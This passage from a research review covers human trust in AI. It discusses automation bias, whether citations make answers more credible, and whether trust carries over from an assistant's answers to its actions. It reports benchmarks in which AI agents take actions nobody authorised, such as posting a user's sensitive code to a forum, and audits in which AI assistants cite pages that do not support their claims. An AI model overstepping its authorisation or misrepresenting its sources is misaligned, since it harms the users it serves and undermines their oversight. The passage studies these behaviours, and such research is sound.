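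Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These scores average all six cases, although the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If those three cases account for the whole adjusted difference in reasoning scores, the difference on each was about 28 points.

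The trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians with flawed recommendations received bad advice on three cases where their colleagues received good advice, so either the bad advice or the lack of good advice could have lowered their scores. The results show that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, but they don't establish that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Shaw and Nave's experiment does show that flawed advice can be worse than none, though it used puzzles and mostly had no money at stake.

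### Do expertise, accountability and warnings protect people?

Expertise should help people recognise an error once they look at it, but it may do less to make them look. The pilots who shut down an engine knew, by their own account, what they should have checked. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the research up to 2010 that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. However, neither the engine-fire study nor the physician trial compared experts with novices, so they can show that experts make such errors but not how much their knowledge protects them. General ability seems to give some protection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow them.

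The evidence that accountability reduces over-trust is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only when they reanalysed the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Among Skitka's students, those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but relying on the aid may have led them to describe it that way afterwards.

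People may treat a computer as a member of the team and slack off, as they often do in groups, according to Aviation Today. If so, adding another person might not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the simulator while the other helped to monitor it and did arithmetic problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone.

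The same experiment tested whether warnings help. All the students heard that the aid was fallible. Some heard only that they could verify its instructions, others that they must verify them, and a third group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. On average, the students followed the following numbers of wrong instructions out of six:

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
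|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 |
| They must verify | 3.31 |
| They must verify, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. It cut commission errors by about a third, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

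The result may be because the two kinds of error require different kinds of vigilance. A student who remembers the warning can check a wrong instruction on the screen against a gauge. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds the student to check, so the only defence is to keep watching every gauge, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but the article would not normally cover an assistant that rebooks flights. As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date, to December 2027 at the latest for many of these systems.

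There is little evidence that awareness of the bias protects people from it. The best evidence is that students made fewer commission errors when they had learned about the bias minutes earlier, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted for weeks. The physicians still followed some bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced their errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system, although they can only override errors they notice.

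In a paper on omission errors with alerting systems, Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that users are at fault. That makes training or new procedures look like the natural remedy, although these do not address all the causes.

A warning about a particular case may work better than a general one because it shows people where to focus their effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested the two kinds of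 information together, but the benchmark figure was the same for every case, so only the traffic light could have helped physicians tell the flawed recommendations from the sound ones.

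## Do cited sources help people judge an answer?

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make the answer look well supported to people who never open the link. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, but only in systems that answered questions and took no actions.

### Links make answers look more credible

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the text of Google's AI summaries for the same nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control leads to more or less crime. One group saw the text plain, another saw it with clickable links, and a third saw it laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point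 scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points. To test whether the quality of the links also mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer to seven of the queries, with one bad link in each. Five of these links didn't work, and two led to irrelevant pages. People trusted the versions with a bad link 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

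The other two answers already had faulty citations. When asked about government policies to fight inflation, Google's system had included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links raised trust in that answer too.

People trusted the same words only 0.04 points less when they believed AI had written them. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups, a gap that large appeared in more than a quarter of the reshuffles, so chance could explain it. The AI label had a clearer effect on people's willingness to share an answer with a friend, lowering it by 0.14 points.

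Another group saw coloured highlighting, which Li and Aral describe as showing the AI's confidence. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral conclude that it does so whether the confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone. People saw either orange alone or both colours, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If the two versions appeared about equally often, showing both colours hardly changed trust. The orange marked claims for which Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online, so some of the lost trust may have been deserved.

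*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own, whereas the researchers chose the queries in *Human Trust in AI Search*. ChatGPT wrote answers of up to three sentences, which appeared with zero, one or five numbered citations. The citations pointed either to pages that a web search had found for that answer or, for other participants, to pages found for somebody else's question. One citation raised trust almost as much as five. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

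Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support a weaker claim, since random citations added only 0.13 points and relevant ones added 0.39. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes both effects look more certain than they are.

Participants rated answers with random citations 0.27 points lower on average than answers with relevant ones, but they rarely checked where the citations led. They had to hover over a number to see the web address, and they did this for only 10% of the answers that had citations. For these checks to explain the whole difference, participants would have had to cut their ratings by almost three points whenever they found a random address, yet they still gave those answers an average of 7.55. Part of the difference may be chance variation between two groups of about 100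 people.

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they think of trust as a willingness to stop monitoring. The data can't show whether people checked because they already doubted the answer or became doubtful because of what they found.

### Links can also improve the answers people give

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

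For each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant, and then gave their own answer. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three links. That makes eight combinations, and each participant saw every one of them once. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
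|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between these effects is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the six-point rise by itself is less certain.

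Kim and colleagues picked questions on which the wrong answer seemed plausible, so people who saw answers with no support agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Adding links made people agree with right answers more often than wrong ones, but those who saw only links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

Assistants that cite sources usually also explain their answers, and the links helped people less when an explanation came with them. People accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers when they had both links and an explanation, only slightly fewer than the 78.2% they accepted with neither.

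Removing the explanations would not necessarily help, because the best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right half the time, as Theta was, people end up with 52.6% correct answers when they see links alone and 51.5% when they see both. Suppose people behaved in the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time. Links alone would then give 69.2% and the combination 74.2%. The combination becomes the better choice once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. (Someone who simply accepted everything from the 90% assistant would do better still.)

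Participants opened at least one link on about a quarter of the questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer well, so the 13-point gap probably overstates how much the pages helped. Those who opened a link still answered these questions wrong 63% of the time, although the pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

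Some people caught errors without opening any sources. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but its conclusion was that Brazil had more than two thirds of the total. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

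### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta's answer was wrong, links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and their confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet their agreement with Theta fell by ten points. If Kim and colleagues had collected only the ratings, their results would have looked much like Li and Aral's.

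The pages Theta linked to generally contained the right answer, so a reader could discover that Theta was wrong. But in Li and Aral's experiment, the text was identical whether or not one of its links was bad, so a participant who noticed a dead link and still trusted the answer had not necessarily made a mistake. Ding and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were right either. These two experiments show that links can raise trust when accuracy stays the same, but not that links lead people to accept more wrong answers.

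Citations can help people rate a claim's accuracy when the source is informative and easy to read. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged a chatbot's claims about a dataset. The chatbot's citations opened a small window that showed the steps and results of the analysis. People who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who didn't.

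The third difference is whether people opened the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they didn't. Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating scales, so their data don't show how many people followed a link. But the group with links averaged only six seconds longer on each answer, which suggests that few read the cited pages.

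### How often does the page support the claim?

Kim and colleagues found a benefit with sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But an assistant may cite a page that does not exist, one that does not support the claim, or one that supports the claim but is out of date.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for the first two problems. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in response to research questions, and then used an automated process to examine each citation. For the 11 leading commercial models, the results ranged as follows:

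- 94% to 100% of links worked.
- 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on the right topic.
- 39% to 77% of the cited pages supported the specific claim.

Users who open a cited link just long enough to see that the page is on the right subject usually feel reassured, often without good reason.

When models were allowed to do more research, sources supported a smaller share of their cited claims. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool uses, such as searches, to 17% with a limit of 150. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a long report could look more thorough than a short one even when its claims were less well supported.

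These support rates may be too low. An AI judged whether each page supported the claim, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. If the AI was uncertain, the claim was counted as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which some readers would not do. Newer models may also cite more accurately than these.

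Other audits give very different figures. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations that three models gave to real papers when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16%, although a second AI judge put that last share at 11%. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which the sources Google cited did not support one claim in nine. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and that across seven models, 50% to 90% of whole responses were not fully supported.

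Some of this variation arises because some figures are for individual statements and others are for whole responses, which fail if any one statement lacks support. If 30% of statements lack support, and failures are independent, about 83% of five-statement responses will contain at least one unsupported statement. If only one in nine statements lacks support, about 45% of such responses still will.

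A claim that its citation doesn't support may still be true, and another source on the assistant's list may support it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI research tools, therefore uses two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all available supporting citations that the answer includes. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Its sources could have provided ten accurate citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

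Users can't judge an answer by how often the assistant cites sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers to questions about the news and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time. Across the six chatbots tested, there was no reliable link between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

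Researchers seem to have paid less attention to whether sources are current. A claim taken from last year's price list would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests if the old page were still online, though they note that a page can change or disappear after an assistant has cited it. An outdated page on refund rules, prices or opening hours could mislead a user as badly as an irrelevant one, and would be harder to spot because its text would match the answer.

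### How often do people open the links?

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to result pages without a summary. The true click rate may be somewhat higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links, and only when the source was the next page the person visited.

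People check cited sources more often when they are taking part in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several assistants in which ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a click rate of only about 12%. The highest rate comes from a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call while they used ChatGPT.

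| Study | Situation | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | Thinking aloud on a video call | Checking a source | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Online quiz | Opening at least one link | 26% |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | User study, ChatGPT | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |
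| Ding and colleagues | Asking one's own questions online | Hovering to see the address | 10% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday browsing | Clicking on one of the first three sources | About 1% |

The systems and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but an experiment in which people open a link on a quarter of the questions probably overstates how much links protect people at home.

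Many searches, such as looking up an actor's age, matter too little to be worth checking, so a 1% click rate does not prove that people trust AI summaries too much. More worryingly, people do not seem to adjust to the quality of the sources. In the user study of several assistants, people checked little and were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. We could learn more from browsing records that showed whether people open links more often when money or health is at stake. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of the research uses general knowledge or fact-checking questions, not the personal questions that people bring to chatbots.

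The effort of checking citations also discourages users from doing it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that responses with in-text citations had nine on average. If checking one citation takes €0.50 worth of the user's time, checking all nine costs €4.50, which is too much for most everyday questions.

Assistants could make sources quicker to check by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. In an experiment described in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-generated answers about a document. Some had the full document, some had passages picked out by a search tool, and some had an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged the answers faster than those with the full document, and about as well. People with the AI's explanation were also fast, but they relied on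 it too much and made more mistakes.

### The refund answer

The traveller learns very little about whether the answer is right from the fact that the assistant's link to the airline's refund page works, since nearly all links do. An official page on the right topic is better evidence, but the answer could still be wrong.

To find out whether the page supports the answer, the traveller has to read the sentences around the 24-hour rule. If those sentences limit the rule to flexible fares, the page supports only part of the answer. The traveller should also look for a date, because the airline may have changed its terms since it published the page or since it sold the ticket. Even if the page is current and fully supports the rule, the traveller still needs to check which fare they bought in the booking confirmation, which the assistant did not cite.

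Whether it is worth checking the source depends on what the traveller plans to do with the answer. Suppose again that 3% of such answers are wrong and a check costs €0.50. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a check may catch far fewer errors than the 80% assumed earlier, so suppose it catches only 13%, taking their 13-point gap as a rough guide. If the traveller is about to cancel a €400 ticket, the check still saves 0.03 × 0.13 × €400 = €1.56 on average, about three times its cost. At this detection rate, a check saves more than it costs when more than about €128 is at stake.

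A traveller who is only curious about the rule loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so they can reasonably leave the link unopened. If they then tell the assistant to cancel the flight, an error in that unchecked answer could cost them €400, and the link may be several messages back in the conversation.

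## Does trust earned by good answers carry over to actions?

Suppose the assistant has also correctly answered the traveller's questions about luggage and airport trains. The traveller may now be more willing to let it cancel the flight. This raises the questions of whether people expect good actions after good answers, and whether they should. The second depends on whether assistants that answer well also act well, that is, finish the errand and do nothing beyond it.

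No published experiment appears to have varied the quality of an assistant's answers and then measured what people let it do. The evidence below therefore comes from related situations, mostly involving alarms or answers.

### When one gauge is unreliable

Psychologists who study automation distinguish system-wide trust from component-specific trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses confidence only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses confidence in the car's other automated functions.

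In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2010), David Keller and Stephen Rice tested whether people trust each automated aid separately or trust all the aids as one system. Rice, Winter and colleagues describe that experiment and those that followed it in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). Participants flew a simulated drone and checked two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. When one aid was unreliable, people also trusted the other one less, although it worked perfectly.

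Half of that system was faulty, so a general loss of trust was perhaps understandable. But the effect persisted with four gauges, when only one of the four aids was imperfect. It also appeared with eight gauges, when one aid was only 70% reliable, and there it was stronger if that aid gave false alarms than if it missed faults.

Rice and colleagues then asked people to imagine a failure. In one survey, 94 Americans read about a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In another, 120 read about a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light was faulty. People who read about a failure also reported less trust in devices that had no known connection with it, such as the autopilot or the antilock brakes. Those who said that automation failures made them feel more negative lost more trust in the other devices, but this explained only about a fifth of the variation.

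All these experiments concern distrust spreading from a bad device. None tested whether an excellent gauge makes people trust a mediocre one beside it, which would be closer to the traveller's case. Some were also small. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a closely related experiment by Keller and Rice, had 36 participants. But an assistant answers and acts under one name in one chat window, so people have more reason to judge it as a whole than they have with separate gauges.

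### What people infer from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from what they have seen a language model do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

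For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This suggests that one good answer does little for trust in an unrelated task. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's revisions, and it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately collected many pairs that were likely to change people's minds.

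When people did generalise, they sometimes made inferences that would have been reasonable about a human expert but were wrong about the model. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of their income consumers would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got that question wrong. It also correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

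These mistakes matter more when wrong answers do more harm. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well their performance matched what people would expect of them. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. In that second ranking, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, so the order rests on small differences. The models are also old, and current ones would probably pass many of the tests that those models failed.

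*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) comes closest to testing whether trust carries over within one assistant. In its experiment, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time when it checked grammar, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

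People's estimates carried over in part from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next was about three points higher. A simpler analysis put the carry-over at about four points. Some of this could reflect temperament, since people who are optimistic about AI tend to give high estimates throughout. But when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their next estimate. The order of the tasks was random, so temperament can't easily explain that result.

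If the same rate applied to actions, a traveller whose confidence in the assistant's answers rose from 70% to 95% would expect seven or eight more successful rebookings in every hundred. Some of that confidence might be undeserved. Links can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens them, and the extra trust could carry over to actions. Users would be slow to correct the mistake through experience, because people in the experiment revised their estimates about half as much as the evidence warranted.

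But all three tasks produced answers. The simulated AI planned trips and booked nothing, so its mistakes could not cancel anyone's flight.

### When people draw a line between advice and action

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can answer questions, write files and send messages. Each student completed five tasks with it and rated it after each one on five-point scales. Three of the tasks show where the students drew the line:

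| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent almost as much with the graded assignment as with the internship advice, although Pochampally and colleagues considered the assignment the highest-stakes task. For the assignment, the agent only named a file, which the student could check before doing anything, whereas the email went to another person and nobody could take it back.

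Students gave the email its low score after the agent had sent it without showing it to them, so the score reflects more than their expectations. All 20 mentioned that they hadn't been shown the email. One had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

These results may be consistent with the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general sense of how competent a system is while deciding separately how much freedom to give it. After the session, 14 of the 20 students rated the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it riskier. A traveller could expect the rebooking to go well and still want to see the dates first. The experiment did not vary the quality of the agent's advice, so it can't show whether worse internship advice would have made the students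 more nervous about the email.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, in which the same people also made both kinds of decision. Over 24 matches, teams decided 387 times whether to let an AI act without first seeing what it would do, and 1,440 times whether to adopt a suggestion they could read.

For the first kind of decision, players raced to buzz in while a moderator read a question. An AI teammate could buzz and answer on its own. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and its chance to answer the question, so buzzing had consequences that an ordinary suggestion does not. A team that lost confidence in an AI could mute it for the rest of the game. One AI buzzed early on a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct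 answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

For the second kind, the human players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw suggestions from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs were banned from the buzzer but still made suggestions here, so a team could keep using an AI's knowledge without trusting it to buzz. A single on/off switch for an assistant would not allow this.

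In their summary, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to adopt correct suggestions and were misled 1.7% of the time (revised to 3.7% and 1.5% in the published version). Both figures cover only visible suggestions, not delegation. The 3.9% appears to be a share of all the answers that teams first got wrong, including those where neither AI was right. When a correct suggestion was available, teams failed to take it 5.6% of the time. The 1.7% is the share of initially correct answers that teams gave up for a wrong suggestion, which is only about ten cases.

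The 1.7% also excludes a more common way of accepting a wrong answer. In about half of the decisions, the players had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, and they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, which implies that players accepted roughly 190 wrong answers, or 13% of all decisions. Many may have been sensible guesses by people who had nothing better, but a user who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar refund rule is in much the same position.

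Gor and colleagues judged the muting decisions against an ideal strategy based on knowing in advance how every AI would perform. By that standard, 73% of the decisions came too late and 9% at the right time. Some delay was unavoidable because teams usually have to see an AI fail before they know to mute it, so these figures don't show that the players were far worse at delegating than at judging suggestions. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points than they would have without muting, and they achieved 79% of the gain that the ideal strategy would have brought.

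Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. They did not isolate whether good suggestions made teams more willing to let the same AI buzz, which would show whether trust carries over from answers to actions.

### From informing the user to deciding for them

Even if an assistant made equally few mistakes in both roles, an error in an action could be harder for the user to handle. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way of describing this difference in 2000. They divided automation into four stages, which follow the steps a person would otherwise take:

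| Stage | In the traveller's errand |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding the airline's refund page |
| Analysing information | Working out whether the rule covers a saver fare |
| Choosing an action | Picking a Sunday flight and deciding to cancel Friday's |
| Carrying out the action | Cancelling, paying and rebooking |

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an assistant might do all the searching but let the traveller choose from three flights. An assistant that only answers factual questions mostly stops at the second stage.

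In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher if it reached a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. Results were generally better with more automation while it worked (an average rank correlation of +0.51). But when it failed and people had to take over, those who had used more automation tended to do worse (−0.34).

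The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do (correlations of +0.68 and −0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose for themselves keep a better understanding of the situation. A traveller who picks the Sunday flight has seen the alternatives and the fare conditions. If the assistant picks it and then fails halfway through, the traveller may not know which flights were available or what the assistant has already cancelled.

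The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the study's results table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis researchers had worked on both. A rank correlation also measures how consistently performance fell, not by how much. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The breakdowns in these experiments also forced people to take over, whereas assistants often fail without any obvious sign. Still, the direction of the effect gives users a reason to ask for better evidence before they let an assistant make a choice than before they accept a fact from it.

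### Do assistants that answer well also act well?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That is too strict if some assistants are generally better than others, because good answers are then evidence that the user has one of the better ones.

Suppose half of all assistants get 95% of answers and 90% of rebookings right, and the other half get 80% of answers and 70% of rebookings right. A traveller who knows nothing else should expect a rebooking to succeed 80% of the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, the assistant has about a 97% chance of being in the better half, so the traveller should expect a rebooking to succeed about 89% of the time. If skill at answering had no connection with skill at rebooking, the traveller should still expect 80%.

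Even when there is a connection, good answers can only show which kind of assistant it is. In this example, no number of good answers could justify an expectation above 90%, and the traveller needed about 98% before letting the assistant cancel a $400 ticket unsupervised. To reach 98%, the traveller would need evidence from rebookings.

Good answers may be a weaker sign that an agent will stay within its authorisation than that it will act skilfully. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents did things that nobody had authorised, using 286 simulated tasks based on 44 real incidents and variations on them. In one task, a user asked an agent to find out why some code would not compile and to consult a forum. The agent reported the correct fix, which would have satisfied a user who judged it by its answer, but it had first posted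 the user's sensitive code on the forum.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an unauthorised action, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its instructions. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

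Overreach may be less common in ordinary errands than the one task in five that Zhang and colleagues say users can expect. They designed each task around a particular temptation, such as a forum with a reply button, and many everyday requests have none. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance, so the agents may have overreached in other ways too.

Across the 24 combinations, the completion rate did not predict the rate of overreach. This is a fairly weak test, because three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, leaving little variation to analyse. It also measures task completion rather than correct answers. The difference between harnesses is more useful to the traveller. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A model's good answers in a chat app may be a poor guide to how it will behave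 inside another company's booking agent.

More capable models may show more restraint when they have written rules to consult. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated company check that they have permission before they act. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra (one of the most capable models at the time) and Sol, looked up the policy before acting in 93% of runs. Astra acted too early in 7.2% of runs and Sol in 9.7%, compared with 32.8% for all the models together.

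Some agents read the rules and still made the wrong decision. Among runs in which the agent had gathered sufficient evidence and the action was forbidden, the four strongest set-ups decided correctly at least 97% of the time, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed models did so only 55% to 60% of the time. These figures are hard to compare with Zhang and colleagues' results, because an employer can write down who may open which file, but a traveller rarely writes down that the return leg must not change.

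### An experiment that would test transfer

To measure transfer directly, researchers would have to control the answers and the actions separately. One possible design has five steps:

1. Participants ask one assistant 20 travel questions and find out after each whether it was right. Chance determines whether they get a version that is right 95% of the time or 70% of the time.
2. A third group gets the 95% answers from an assistant with a different name. If these people also expect more of the booking assistant, good answers have raised their trust in AI generally.
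3. Before seeing any action, everyone estimates how many of 100 rebookings the assistant would get right. They then choose whether to delegate a rebooking or do it themselves, with real money at stake.
4. Everyone then delegates a second errand, including those who declined the first. Without this step, the researchers would observe only the more trusting participants.
5. The assistant performs the second errand identically for all groups. It requests permission for some harmless actions and a few harmful ones, including some that nobody asked for, and the researchers record which ones people allow.

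Suppose the better answers raise people's confidence in the assistant's answering by 20 points, and 30% of that increase carries over, as it did between the tasks Biswas and colleagues used. People's expectations of the assistant's rebookings would then rise by six points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

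The experiment would measure how much trust people transfer from answers to actions. To learn how much they should transfer, researchers would also have to test many real assistants on both questions and errands and see how closely the two sets of scores correlate. Another version of the experiment could begin with a bad action, such as deleting an inbox, and test whether people then stop believing the same assistant's answers.

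## Why do people approve actions they should refuse, and what works better than asking every time?

A permission prompt gives the user a last chance to stop an action, so it helps only if the user refuses harmful actions. The evidence on whether people do so comes mostly from coding agents, which can ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day.

### One dangerous command

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking for permission by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

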